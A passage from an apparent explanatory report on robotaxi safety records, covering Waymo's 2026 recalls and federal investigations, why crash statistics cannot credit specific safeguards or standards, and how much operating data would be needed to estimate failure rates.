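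In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the fix, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. This is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a witness or a camera. Waymo would need about 300 recorded encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars commit violations at fewer than one in a hundred school buses (the 3/p rule).

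Water and roadworks caused similar trouble. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that this was the entire US fleet. As expected with a systematic failure, every car with the same software has the same defect. While it worked on a remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. Narrowing the domain is often the quickest safe response.

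Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible causes. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. More training images could help with the first, but the second is a conflict between two safety rules and can occur even when perception is perfect.

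The problem returned in the autumn. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, and the company then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two further recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo was still working to fix its cars' handling of. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

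Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so those incidents would not have raised its injury rate. Its published comparison leaves out freeways in any case. Crash statistics alone would not have revealed this defect.

NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 accident in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB has opened a separate investigation into the school-bus incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

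### What the records can attribute to design

Waymo's cars differ from human-driven ones in many ways. They have several kinds of sensor, operate only in mapped areas, are designed to obey speed limits, and can get advice from remote staff. The crash rate results from all these differences together, and nobody has published rates for the same cars with one safeguard removed. The 82% reduction therefore does not prove that redundancy or any particular standard works.

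The accident investigations are more informative about redundancy because they follow a single chain of events. The NTSB concluded that switching off the Volvo's emergency brake increased the risk. This engineering judgement concerns one missing layer and does not measure how many crashes such a brake prevents. The Cruise accident suggests a limit to what redundancy can do, since additional sensors did not help when one faulty interpretation determined the response.

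Transparency helped the investigators. Uber's software recorded each classification and predicted path, so the NTSB could trace the failure to the discarded movement history. If a single network had turned images directly into steering commands, the log might have contained only images and commands. The records could have helped prevent the accident only if engineers had searched the logs of earlier, ordinary drives for objects whose classification kept changing.

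None of the investigations and crash studies described here compares cars built to ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 with cars built without those standards, so they provide no evidence about the effects of compliance. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo published its mileage. They recommend that regulators require all operators to report mileage by month and location, which would at least allow comparisons between companies.

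Such a comparison would need a lot of driving. Suppose one fleet has Waymo's current injury-crash rate and another, built to a stricter standard, has half that rate. Each fleet would have to drive about 70 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For serious injuries, each would need more than four billion miles. Even a clear difference would not show that the standard caused it, because companies that follow a standard may also be more careful in other ways.

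### Operating records outside road traffic

Auto GCAS has a service record, but it protects aircraft flown by people. The other examples above, such as the driverless train in Berlin, Boeing's taxiing trials and the simulated robot arm, are demonstrations and experiments, so they do not provide a failure rate in service.

A warehouse operator could fairly easily collect the data to estimate a camera network's miss rate. Suppose 100 trucks each run for 4,000 hours a year, with a laser scanner as the guard, and each truck encounters one person an hour in its path. That makes 400,000 encounters a year. If the camera network misses one person in a thousand, the log will contain about 400 times the scanner had to stop a truck, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about 10%. Because the scanner stops the truck, the operator can count these misses without anybody being hurt, although the log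 would omit people whom both devices miss.

The same log would be much weaker evidence about the complete truck. After a year without a dangerous failure, the operator could claim with 95% confidence only that dangerous failures occur less than once per 133,000 hours. That limit is within the SIL 1 band and is 7.5 times the rate allowed for the truck.
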